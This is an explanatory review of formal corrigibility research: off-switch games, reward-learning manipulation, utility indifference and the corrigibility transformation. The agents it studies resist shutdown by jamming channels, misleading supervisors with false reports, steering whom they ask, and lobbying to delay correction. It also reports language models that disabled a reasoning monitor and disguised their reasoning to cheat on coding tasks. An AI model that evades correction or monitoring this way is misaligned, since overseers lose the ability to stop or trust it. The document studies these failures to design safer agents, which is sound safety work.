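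The proposed remedy is to let the person say that neither option is better. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the robot then compares options on each of the person's concerns separately, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning no other move is better overall. This is weaker than the original theorem, because other moves may be undominated too. If acting at once is better for speed and deferring is better for safety, the robot can't choose between them from its preferences alone. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot is undecided in such cases and takes no action, so its caution comes from an added rule for undecided cases.

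### When the robot's model is wrong

So far, the robot has had an accurate model of what its supervisor might want, even if it was unsure which possibility was true. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in that model. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is an earlier name for assistance games.

In Carey's scenarios, a human recommends an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. The robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ:

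| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky option, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot doesn't know θ, has the right probabilities for it, and treats the human's recommendations as evidence about it. It therefore has the uncertainty that the off-switch game requires. But it calculates that the risky option is better for either value of θ, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

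In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which adds −2.5 to her average payoff. Even if she earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, she would lose 0.6 on average, so no strategy makes the robot worth using.

Carey then gives the robot a chance to shut down, for a reward of 0, after it has chosen the risky option but before the damage is done. When the human says "shut down", the faulty robot still carries on, because 0 is less than either 2 or 54.

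Hard-coding the robot to shut down when told helps. The faulty robot is no better informed than before, but it now shuts down when ordered, whatever it believes. The human can therefore recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. She earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

This fix works only while the robot has to pass through the place where the human can stop it. If there is another route to the same outcome, the faulty robot takes it to avoid being shut down by mistake, since the human occasionally gives a wrong order. A large reward for shutting down removes the robot's reason for the detour, but robots without the error then also shut down instead of working, and the human gets nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on is more promising. It succeeds if the detour lowers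 the robot's payoff even slightly. If the robot gains a little from the detour, perhaps because it can reuse parts of the shutdown button, it avoids the button and the human loses as before.

Carey also examines a test for faulty models that Milli and colleagues had proposed. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are accurate, it starts to act on its own judgement. Otherwise, it obeys for good. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, and a human who always orders the better one. The robot treats both as one action, so it predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

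Carey chose these numbers to make a rare error decisive. If the risky option lost 10 instead of 50 when θ is 1, the human could gain on average. But the faulty robot would still ignore her, because its disobedience depends on the direction of the error, not the size of the loss. The scenarios are also not evidence of how often such errors occur.

Defenders of assistance games can fairly object that any design fails if somebody programs it wrongly. Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for that situation. It should work when other assurances have failed, so it should depend on as few parts of the system as possible, ideally on a small module whose code people can verify. In an assistance game, the robot's willingness to shut down depends on its prior, its reward function and its way of telling actions apart, and an error in any of them can remove that willingness.

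### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, the robot's reason to defer weakens as it learns. In the table of error rates, the supervisor error rate that the robot tolerates falls from 39% to 1.5% as its confidence rises from 70% to 99%. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it gains nothing from being corrected. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research group of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

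The robot may not need to defer even while it is still learning. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could discover U by watching her, it could earn 1.4 in the example by learning first and then deciding for itself, compared with 1.17 for deferring to a supervisor who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, since a robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then act on it without deferring.

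A confident robot can also dismiss a correction as a mistake. Suppose the supervisor is right 95% of the time and presses a stop button that the robot is free to ignore. A robot that was 70% sure the action was good lowers its estimate to 11% and stops. A robot that was 99% sure lowers its estimate only to 84%, so it concludes that the supervisor is probably wrong and continues, expecting to gain about 1.2.

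A second press of the off switch would convince the robot to stop, as long as it believes that the human's mistakes are independent. If it believes instead that she has a lasting misconception, the second press gives it no new evidence. A robot that assigns zero probability to the action being bad will continue however many times she presses the switch.

Designers have to decide what the robot is uncertain about, so they can unintentionally give some possibilities a probability of exactly zero. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about human preferences, but only about the colour, so it might gladly accept a correction about that while having no doubt that it should make paperclips.

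Defenders reply that an agent with a correct model loses nothing by this. If the robot is rightly certain that an action is worth +2 to its supervisor, she loses that value by stopping it, and she would want the robot to ignore her if she knew what it knew. A robot that is right to be 99% sure defers only to the extent that her judgement is likely to be better than its own. Carey cites a similar theorem by Milli and colleagues, which states that departing from the human's orders does no harm on average if the robot has the correct probabilities for what she wants.

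This reply seems right, but it covers only the case in which the supervisor has least need to correct the robot. Suppose again that she errs 5% of the time and that the robot is 99% sure of each action. If its confidence is justified, making it defer lowers the average value by 0.07, from 1.95 to 1.88. But if its model is wrong and only 60% of these actions are good, making it defer raises the average value by 1.08, from 0 to 1.08. Designers who see more than about a 6% chance that the model is this badly wrong should therefore want the robot to defer even when it calculates that it shouldn't.

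The robot can't make this calculation for itself, because its 99% is supposed to include every doubt it has. Designers could try to give it more doubts by having it consider more goals and more ways people might express them. Carey notes that reasoning about all possible worlds and all possible value functions is intractable, so designers will have to use shortcuts, and each shortcut could introduce another error. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* instead proposes that the agent should accept that its whole formula for learning from its programmers may be wrong, and should therefore let them watch and correct what it does. The agent would not treat this possibility as one more uncertainty to average over, and the article concedes that this sense of being wrong is hard to formalise.

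## Corrections that the agent can influence

A robot with a fixed goal wants to be in room A, but its supervisor means to send it elsewhere. The robot can jam its radio or get her to choose room A. Turner's ten-step model allows only the jamming, because nothing the robot does affects which policy she sends. He remarked that the more a correction depends on the state of the world, the less an agent gains by blocking it and the more it gains by influencing it.

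Suppose the robot in the hub example has a different reward for ending up at each of the three places. If the supervisor always sends it to room B, it has a reason to block her unless B is its favourite, which is true in a third of the possible rankings. If she chooses between A and B based on the robot's reports about the rooms, it has no reason to block her when its favourite is A or B, which covers two thirds of the rankings. If its reports can lead her to choose any of the three places, it never has a reason to block her. Whatever its ranking, the robot then accepts correction and ends up where it already wanted to go, so a supervisor who counted accepted corrections would see perfect compliance.

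### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of steering in agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In the paper's model, a learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, based on the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The agent maximises the reward it expects under whichever function it ends up with. Its actions are part of the history, so they can affect which function that is.

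The running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker goal is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. Formally, each possible environment μ must determine a probability P(R | μ) for each reward function R, such that for every history h

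P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all the environments. The history then affects the agent's beliefs about its goal only by telling it which environment it is in. A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions it expects to end up with, and unriggable if it can't.

The child's process can have any of these properties, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

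- If it knows that they agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If it knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask, and it asks its mother because the banker goal pays more.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents would in fact disagree, the goal depends on whom it asks, so no fact about the environment settles it.

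Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. The converse holds in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same optimal behaviour, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. The goals in this substitute can be odd. For the child with independent parents, if both would say "banker", the goal becomes 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

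An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

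### Giving up reward by every goal

An agent with a riggable process may do something that is worse by every goal it could adopt. Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", and that asking its mother lowers its reward by 1 whichever goal it ends up with. Asking its mother would give it 10 − 1 = 9 and asking its father would give it 1, so it asks its mother and accepts the loss to get a goal that is easier to satisfy. Asking its father would have been better by either goal, with a reward of 10 instead of 9 by the banker goal and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor goal.

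Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function, and that every riggable process leads to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions. An agent with a riggable process may therefore avoid these choices, but only because of the particular reward functions it has.

They also trained simulated robots on a small grid. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south, the father is one square to the west, and the mother is two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and each step costs 0.1. Until the robot asks somebody, it gives the two goals equal weight. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer is the correct one, and compared this robot with another whose goal was whatever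 the mother would say:

| What the parents would say | What the robot does | Reward it expects | True reward | True reward if the mother's answer defines the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

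When the robot knows that its parents disagree, it knows what its mother will say. But it acquires the banker goal only by hearing her say it, so it makes a pointless trip to ask her. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because the answer would leave it with a goal that yields little reward. Avoiding the question blocks correction just as jamming a radio would, though the robot never touches the correction channel. When it can't predict the answers, it asks its father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong career whenever he contradicts its mother.

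### Defining the goal by what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues propose removing the agent's influence by giving it a counterfactual goal. They use the example of a reward function in an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If they instead tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a message, but the message gives it no information about its goal.

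Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by choosing a default policy and setting the agent's goal to whatever the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. In the grid experiment, the default policy was to walk straight to the mother.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives two requirements for an agent that learns from the feedback people would have given if it had followed a default policy. The default policy should influence people's feedback as little as possible. The agent must also be able to work out what they would have said, which it can do if the causes of their feedback are learnable and work the same way in the imagined case as in the real one.

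The method fits poorly with perfect corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle much in advance, whereas perfect corrigibility lets a supervisor install any policy at any time. If she realises at step ten that the default policy was a bad choice, an agent with a counterfactual goal will treat her complaint only as evidence of what she would have said under that default.

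### Rewards that arrive wrong

Feedback can also be wrong without the agent intending it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the agent observes. The two are equal in accurate states, and regret depends only on the true reward.

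They prove a no-free-lunch theorem much like Turner's. If any true reward function could occur together with any corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two environments add up to t. Turner's theorem covers an agent that cannot learn about the true reward. This agent receives feedback at every step but is no better off, because the same feedback is consistent with any true reward function.

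Limiting the corruption may not help much. Suppose the agent knows that the rewards it observes in certain states are accurate, and that at most q of the other n states are corrupt, where q is at least 2. Suppose also that it can reach every state from every other, that it can stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues prove that even a Bayesian agent, which treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects, can then have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n. If n is 100, it can lose an average of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

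After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one that looks best. But the same observations could come from an environment in which this state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while the state that looks worst is also corrupt and has a true reward of 1. The agent never finds out, because it learns about a state's reward only by being in that state. The proof requires a prior that makes some state look strictly better than the rest, which nearly all priors do. This is a worst-case result, but an agent whose prior is accurate would do as well on average as its observations allow.

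Turner proved that perfect correction removes all long-run regret in environments where the agent can reach any state from any other. The Bayesian agent is in such an environment and can still lose nearly everything, because nobody ever gives it a policy that is right for the true reward.

One partial remedy is to make the agent optimise less hard. A quantilising agent visits every state, then randomly picks one with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. This bound applies when corrupt states are rare, high rewards are common, and the agent can reach and stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues tested the approach on a grid with one corrupt square, where an ordinary Q-learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009 per step and quantilising agents averaged 0.67 to 0.77.

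### Checking reports against each other

A stronger remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the rewards of states other than the one it is in. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt, meaning that the agent's observations from it may be false. If the agent observes from both states that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1, those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. If it could observe each state's reward only from that state, it would see the same values but couldn't rule out that both states are worth 0, or that both are worth 1.

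Everitt and colleagues prove that with decoupled feedback an agent can learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time, and that the Bayesian agent's average regret then goes to zero. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other and that at most q states are corrupt. It also assumes that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be accurate or from more than 2q different states, so that correct reports outnumber false ones. The expected time may still be long. The proof's upper bound is about 17,500 steps for an environment as small as the hub with open doors, though the real time would be far shorter.

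Some ways of teaching an agent meet these conditions more easily than others. A person can evaluate any situation for the agent while it is back in the laboratory, where designers can make sure its sensors work. Stories can describe almost any state and are available in many places. An agent that learns by watching a person mostly gets information about nearby states, which may not give it enough independent reports. Everitt and colleagues suggest that combining several sources is probably safest.

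A majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the report. This is plausible for a wet sensor, but a supervisor whom the robot has misled gives the same wrong answer wherever the robot asks. Suppose the robot goes to the hub, room A and room B, and in each place asks her which room she wants. If one of these places garbles her answer, the other two outvote it. But if the robot has misled her into thinking that room B is flooded, she says "room A" all three times. The agent can't tell consistently false feedback from true feedback. Everitt and colleagues say that errors in human judgement probably need different assumptions.

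### Informing and steering

One might object that all teaching involves influence. A pupil's questions affect what the teacher says, and a robot's report of a real flood in room B should change its supervisor's orders.

The formal definitions allow this because they concern the reward function, not the supervisor's order. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reward function gives a value to every complete history, so it already covers what the supervisor wants if room B floods. An honest report leaves that function unchanged and changes only which policy is best under it. If the robot invents the flood and then adopts her resulting order as its goal, the goal depends on the lie.

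Unriggability can be tested by checking whether the robot's actions predictably change its average belief. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its supervisor wants room A. If it asks her and believes her answer, it has a 60% chance of becoming certain of A and a 40% chance of becoming certain of B, so its average belief in A stays at 60%. If it first tells her about the imaginary flood, it might expect her to say "room A" 90% of the time. If it still takes her answer at face value, its average belief in A rises to 90%, as it could have predicted before speaking. The robot can fail the test without lying, for example by mentioning the damp in room B but not the equal damp in room A.

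A goal-uncertain robot with an accurate model of its supervisor passes, because it knows that it invented the flood and that her answer is therefore worthless as evidence. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has reason to influence people's feedback only to make it more informative about the true reward. They assume that the feedback does not affect the world or the rewards, and that the true reward does not affect how the world changes. The agent also needs a correct model of how feedback depends on what people want. Designers have to supply that model, and the usual one, in which people act roughly rationally on their preferences, doesn't describe a person the agent has deceived.

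Even an agent that seeks only information may get it in unacceptable ways. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. If the interrogation only made the user reveal existing preferences, it would not count as steering, so designers would need to give the agent some other reason not to do it.

The distinction also assumes that the goal exists before the robot asks about it. A supervisor may have no preference between the rooms until the robot describes them, and may then choose whichever it describes first. As with the parents who disagree, no fact determines the goal, and every way of asking influences it. Designers could choose a default way of asking and define her goal by her answer, but then their choice would partly determine what she wants.

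### The wrong correction, on time

Turner's Proposition F.246 limits proportional regret to 1 − γ^(t+k) because the supervisor installs a policy that is optimal for the true reward. Suppose she wants room B, the doors are open and γ = 0.9. A fixed-goal robot that prefers room A goes there and falsely reports that B is flooded. She immediately installs the policy "go to room A and stay there", which takes full effect. She could have installed any other policy, so the pair has perfect corrigibility. But the robot's proportional regret is 1, when the right policy would have limited it to 0.19.

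Turner does not analyse this case, but his bound is easy to extend to it. If the robot has a 10% chance of misleading the supervisor, whatever the true reward is, and she otherwise installs the right policy, the bound on expected proportional regret is the same as for a single message with a 10% chance of getting lost. Unlike a lost message, a misguided correction can replace a good policy with a bad one. Sending it again doesn't help, and the supervisor may have no sign that anything went wrong.

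If the robot can always get the human to send the same policy, her corrections no longer improve the worst case. Her choice then depends on what the robot tells her rather than on what she wants, so the robot behaves the same way whether the true reward is R or −R. The minimum of 1/2 from Turner's no-free-lunch theorem applies again, however quickly and reliably her corrections arrive.

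## Agents designed to accept correction

A robot that misleads its supervisor does so because it expects to achieve its current goal better if she doesn't change that goal. Several researchers have tried to design agents without this motive. They assume the agent's initial goal may well be wrong and change how the agent values correction. Unlike the off-switch game, most of their designs therefore don't require the agent to already want what its supervisor wants.

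### Compensation for being corrected

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an AI whose motives nobody fully knows and a person ready to blow it up with a detonator at the first hint of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead imagines an AI that is indifferent to whether the explosives go off, and so has no reason to do any of this.

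A fixed reward for shutting down does not make an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose again that staying in room A is worth a further 99 to the robot, that its supervisor has a 2% chance of pressing the button after this step, and that jamming the button lowers the robot's reward by 1. If its designers give it 5 for shutting down after a press and 0 for carrying on, a press lowers its total from 99 to 5. Jamming avoids an average loss of 0.02 × 94 = 1.88, which is more than 1, so the robot jams the button. If they give it 200 for shutting down, a press raises its total, so it has a reason to provoke one. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will give up reward to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause one if it is too high.

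They then analyse a variation on Armstrong's technique, which calculates the reward instead of fixing it in advance:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N
- If somebody does, U = U_S + f(a), where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N is the agent's normal goal, U_S is the goal of shutting down, and a is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The term f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. For the robot, f = 99 − 5 = 94, so shutting down is worth 5 + 94 = 99, the same as staying on. Jamming now lowers the robot's utility by 1 and has no benefit. After a press, the robot still shuts down, because it gets the 94 either way and shutting down adds 5.

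With this term, the agent won't give up any normal reward to make a button press more or less likely. But the term has to change with the reward the agent expects. If an initially indifferent agent won the lottery, it would have a reason to resist shutdown unless the term rose by as much as its expected reward.

Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, such an agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody will. Suppose the robot can save 0.01 by building its helper without a radio receiver, and that an uncontrollable helper would make a shutdown worth −1,000 instead of 5. The compensation rises to 99.01 + 1,000, so the robot expects 99.01 with or without a press and leaves out the receiver. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery and would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command.

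For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to keep its supervisor informed. If sending an honest report lowers the robot's utility by 0.01 and affects only whether she presses the button, the robot doesn't send it. It is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, but it does nothing to ensure that she knows when to stop it.

The agent can gain by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed after bad news. In one example, a coin toss gives it a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected reward is 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected reward given no press is then 10, so the compensation gives the agent 10 after tails as well. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something destructive after every disappointment so that people press it. Soares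 and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this, but they consider the agent's lack of any incentive to preserve shutdown harder to fix.

### The car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps and can change their own reward function. In its running example, an agent manages a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars worth 2 each or ten electric cars worth 1 each. After six steps, people press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars in a step and use the rest of its capacity to lobby to have the button pressed earlier or later.

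Without a correction term, the simulated agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. If one round of lobbying delayed the press by two steps, the agent alternated between building and lobbying, and the press never came. Holtman varied the reward for electric cars after the press. At one setting of lobbying power, the agent delayed the press when the reward was 1.5, did not lobby at 2, and hastened the press at 2.5.

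His correction function makes the agent calculate the balance itself at the moment of the press:

f_c = V_N − V_S

V_N is the value the agent would get from then on by pursuing the old goal, and V_S is the value it will get by pursuing the new one. With 19 steps left and γ = 0.9, petrol cars would have been worth about 173 and electric cars will be worth about 86, so the agent receives a single reward of about 86. In the simulations with this correction, the agent never lobbied, even when one round of lobbying could have moved the press by five steps. It also gains nothing from the arm in the coin example, because the reward depends on the situation at the time of the press, and after tails it would receive only what tails was worth.

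The corrected agent still ignored the coming button press when it invested. It spent a step improving the petrol line just before people banned petrol cars, and never used that line again. It also wouldn't give up one car to protect its electric line from a fault due at step ten, so the factory stood idle from that step on. Holtman fixes the second problem by adding a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the new goal couldn't earn at least a set minimum from the current state of the world. The agent then protects the electric line. It also stops building helpers that go on making petrol cars after the press, but it might still build an unstoppable helper that makes only petrol engines, because the new reward function counts finished cars.

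Holtman proves that his agent is corrigible under several conditions. The agent must be able to keep its reward function intact without sacrificing reward, and nothing in its environment may respond to which reward function it has. Two imaginary animals show how the first condition can fail. The Unstoppable Weasel chews through the agent's wiring whatever the agent does. The Bribal Cat offers extra petrol cars if the agent deletes its correction function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. Holtman warns that a large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to alter its reward function.

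A small side benefit can also decide what an indifferent agent does. The agent left the button alone when disabling it lowered that step's output by 1%, but disabled or pressed it when disabling it raised output by 1%. Designers therefore need to make interference hard enough to outweigh such benefits. Holtman suggests a control centre that regularly sends signed messages permitting the agent to continue, with silence counting as a press. A robot that jammed its radio would then stop itself, so to avoid correction it would have to forge the signature or attack the centre.

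Small errors in the compensation do no harm as long as interference lowers the agent's utility enough. In the robot's case, jamming removes a 2% chance of a press and lowers utility by 1, so the compensation can fall short by up to 50 before the robot jams. If jamming lowers utility by only 0.01, the largest safe error is 0.5. Holtman tested an error by giving his agent only 90% of the correct compensation. The agent then took some account of what happens after the press, so it stopped building helpers that it could not shut down, but it also lobbied twice for a delay.

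### Acting as if correction could be refused

The method in *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, never has to balance two goals against each other. It first gives the agent a way to refuse any update at no cost, so that the agent has no need to jam a radio or mislead anyone. It then removes the reason to refuse. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring by its original goal if it refused all updates, and it receives that prediction as its score whether it refuses or not. A small bonus δ for accepting breaks the tie:

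score(s, a) = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Here Q is the predicted total reward from taking action a in state s. The agent receives the score as soon as it has chosen and considers only the present score, as if its discount factor were 0. It therefore has no incentive to influence which goal it will have later.

Take the robot in room A again, where staying pays 1 now and 99 later, and jamming pays nothing now. The supervisor has a 2% chance of sending it somewhere its proxy reward is always zero. With δ = 0.5, its options compare as follows:

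| Action | Value by the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and refuse updates | 100 | 100 |
| Stay and accept updates | 98.02 | 100.5 |
| Jam the radio and refuse updates | 99 | 99 |
| Jam the radio and accept updates | 99 | 99.5 |

Under its original goal, the robot would refuse the update if it could and jam the radio if it couldn't, but it gets the best new score by staying and accepting the update. According to Hudson's Theorem 3.1, the transformation works for every goal that assigns no value to its own survival. The new goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain to survive every update sent through the designated channel.

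The theorem also implies that, until the first update request, the transformed agent earns as much reward under the original goal as an agent that has that goal and can refuse updates. This part relies on Condition 1, that an action affects the rest of the world in the same way whichever goal the agent has. The condition fails if, for example, people give a robot the keys to more rooms because they know it accepts correction. Hudson expects most such differences to favour corrigible agents.

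The coin example is not a problem here. If the agent can refuse a shutdown, pressing the button after tails doesn't turn a reward of 0 into 10, so the arm is useless. But if the agent could prevent updates without losing any reward, it would be indifferent to doing so, so disrupting the designated channel has to reduce its reward at least slightly. The basic transformation also gives the agent no reason to make its helpers corrigible. An extended version penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but somebody has to list those actions, and Hudson leaves a full definition of them to others.

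Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in two grid environments. In one, an agent had to cross two squares on its way to a goal, each with a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. One signal came through the designated channel and the other did not, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. The transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs, depending on whether the other signal was active at the start, which is about as often as the square sent the designated signal. All other versions accepted it in less than 10% of runs, including one that received a large reward for doing so. An agent that could not refuse shutdown learned to disable the designated signal in 62% and 80% of runs.

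In the other environment, the agent earned a reward for any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. A standard agent refused the update about 95% of the time. The transformed agent accepted it 95% to 98% of the time and refused it at most 0.2% of the time. An agent that could not refuse avoided the supervised fruit instead, picking an average of 0.3 pieces where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.8 for the standard agent.

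The third test used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning, and the prompt included a warning that their code would not run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, and they tried to disguise their reasoning 17% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, these rates fell to 1% and 0.1%.

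The fall from 73% to 1% is weak evidence for the method, because the new prompt told the models not to disable the monitor. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, because every version of the prompt, including the new one, told the models that disguising their reasoning could help them avoid detection. But the new prompt also told them to think and write as though they were going to disable the monitor, which would have left them nothing to hide. Kimi-K2.5 produced most of the disguised reasoning, and its rate fell from 47% to 0.2%.

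Hudson cautions that an agent may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, and that it may prevent a shutdown by accident. The hub example illustrates the first problem. If the doors lock and the robot's proxy favours room A, the transformed robot walks into A at once, because its score depends only on what the old goal would earn without correction. When the correction comes, the robot accepts the new policy but remains locked in A. Holtman's agent would do the same unless a further penalty, like the one that protected the electric line, gave it a reason to wait. A goal-uncertain robot that expected instructions would wait at the hub.

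### Utilities in order of rank

Nayebi gives the agent separate utilities for safety and for its task, with weights that let the safety utilities prevail. His theorem covers a one-round game based on the partially observable off-switch game, in which the agent can also send the human messages. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. The weights in this table are one set that satisfies his conditions:

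| Utility | What earns the highest value | Range | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for the human's approval | −1 or 1 | 10 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 6 |
| Truthfulness | Sending only true messages | −1 or 1 | 5 |
| Low impact | Leaving other possible goals as attainable as before | −1 to 0 | 4 |
| Task | Doing the task well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

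If the agent waits for approval instead of acting without it, deference rises from −1 to 1, which is worth 20. The agent could lose at most 10 in truthfulness, 4 in low impact and 2 on the task, so waiting gains at least 4 overall. Replacing a lie with a true message gains 10 and loses at most 6, and avoiding the largest impact gains 4 and loses at most 2. In the exact version of the theorem, every optimal agent therefore waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible, and it pursues its task only within those limits.

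The result holds regardless of what the human knows or how irrational she is, because the agent gets the reward for waiting whatever the outcome. Under this scheme, the assistant deciding whether to run code on a person's computer would always ask her. It could also tell her truthfully which kind of code it had, so the pair could reach the full value of 2 instead of 7/4.

Always asking does not guarantee a good result, though. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are independent by giving an example of each without the other. In the first, an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything. The corrigible agent waits, gets permission and takes the harmful action. In the second, an action is always slightly good and switching off is worth 0. An agent that disables the switch and acts immediately does some good but violates the requirements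 for corrigibility. If the human is vigilant and switching off is not harmful in itself, the ranked utilities do guarantee a net benefit of at least zero.

### When the utilities are slightly wrong

In practice, designers would have to learn these utilities from data. Nayebi allows for an error ε, which is the shortfall in the agent's planning plus four times the error in its total utility. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most Cε, where C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three safety margins. With the example weights, C = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1. If planning falls short by 0.01 and the utility is never wrong by more than 0.01, then ε = 0.05 and the agent fails at most 5% of the time.

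The word "never" makes this condition hard to satisfy, because the theorem uses the largest error across all possible situations. A learned utility that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong in rare situations, which may well include attempts to correct the agent.

Over several rounds the guarantee becomes much weaker. An unsafe action now may improve the agent's rewards in all later rounds, so each safety margin has to exceed everything the agent might gain later. Nayebi's proof shows that weights alone can achieve this only if γ is below 1/3, and the required order of the weights seems to push the limit below 0.1. For larger γ he suggests clipping rewards, but the proof does not work out how clipping would affect the margins. The bound on failure also contains the factor

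1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where T is the number of rounds. With γ = 0.05, three rounds already multiply the error by 421.

Two further multi-round results by Nayebi are weaker than they seem. He tracks the gradual loss of human control on a scale from 0 to 1 and proves that, if the agent does not fail, the probability of ever exceeding a level λ is at most e^(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and T = 10 rounds, the bound is still 96%. His condition for net benefit requires the lowest task utility in any safe round to be at least as high as the highest possible utility, and even then it allows no error.

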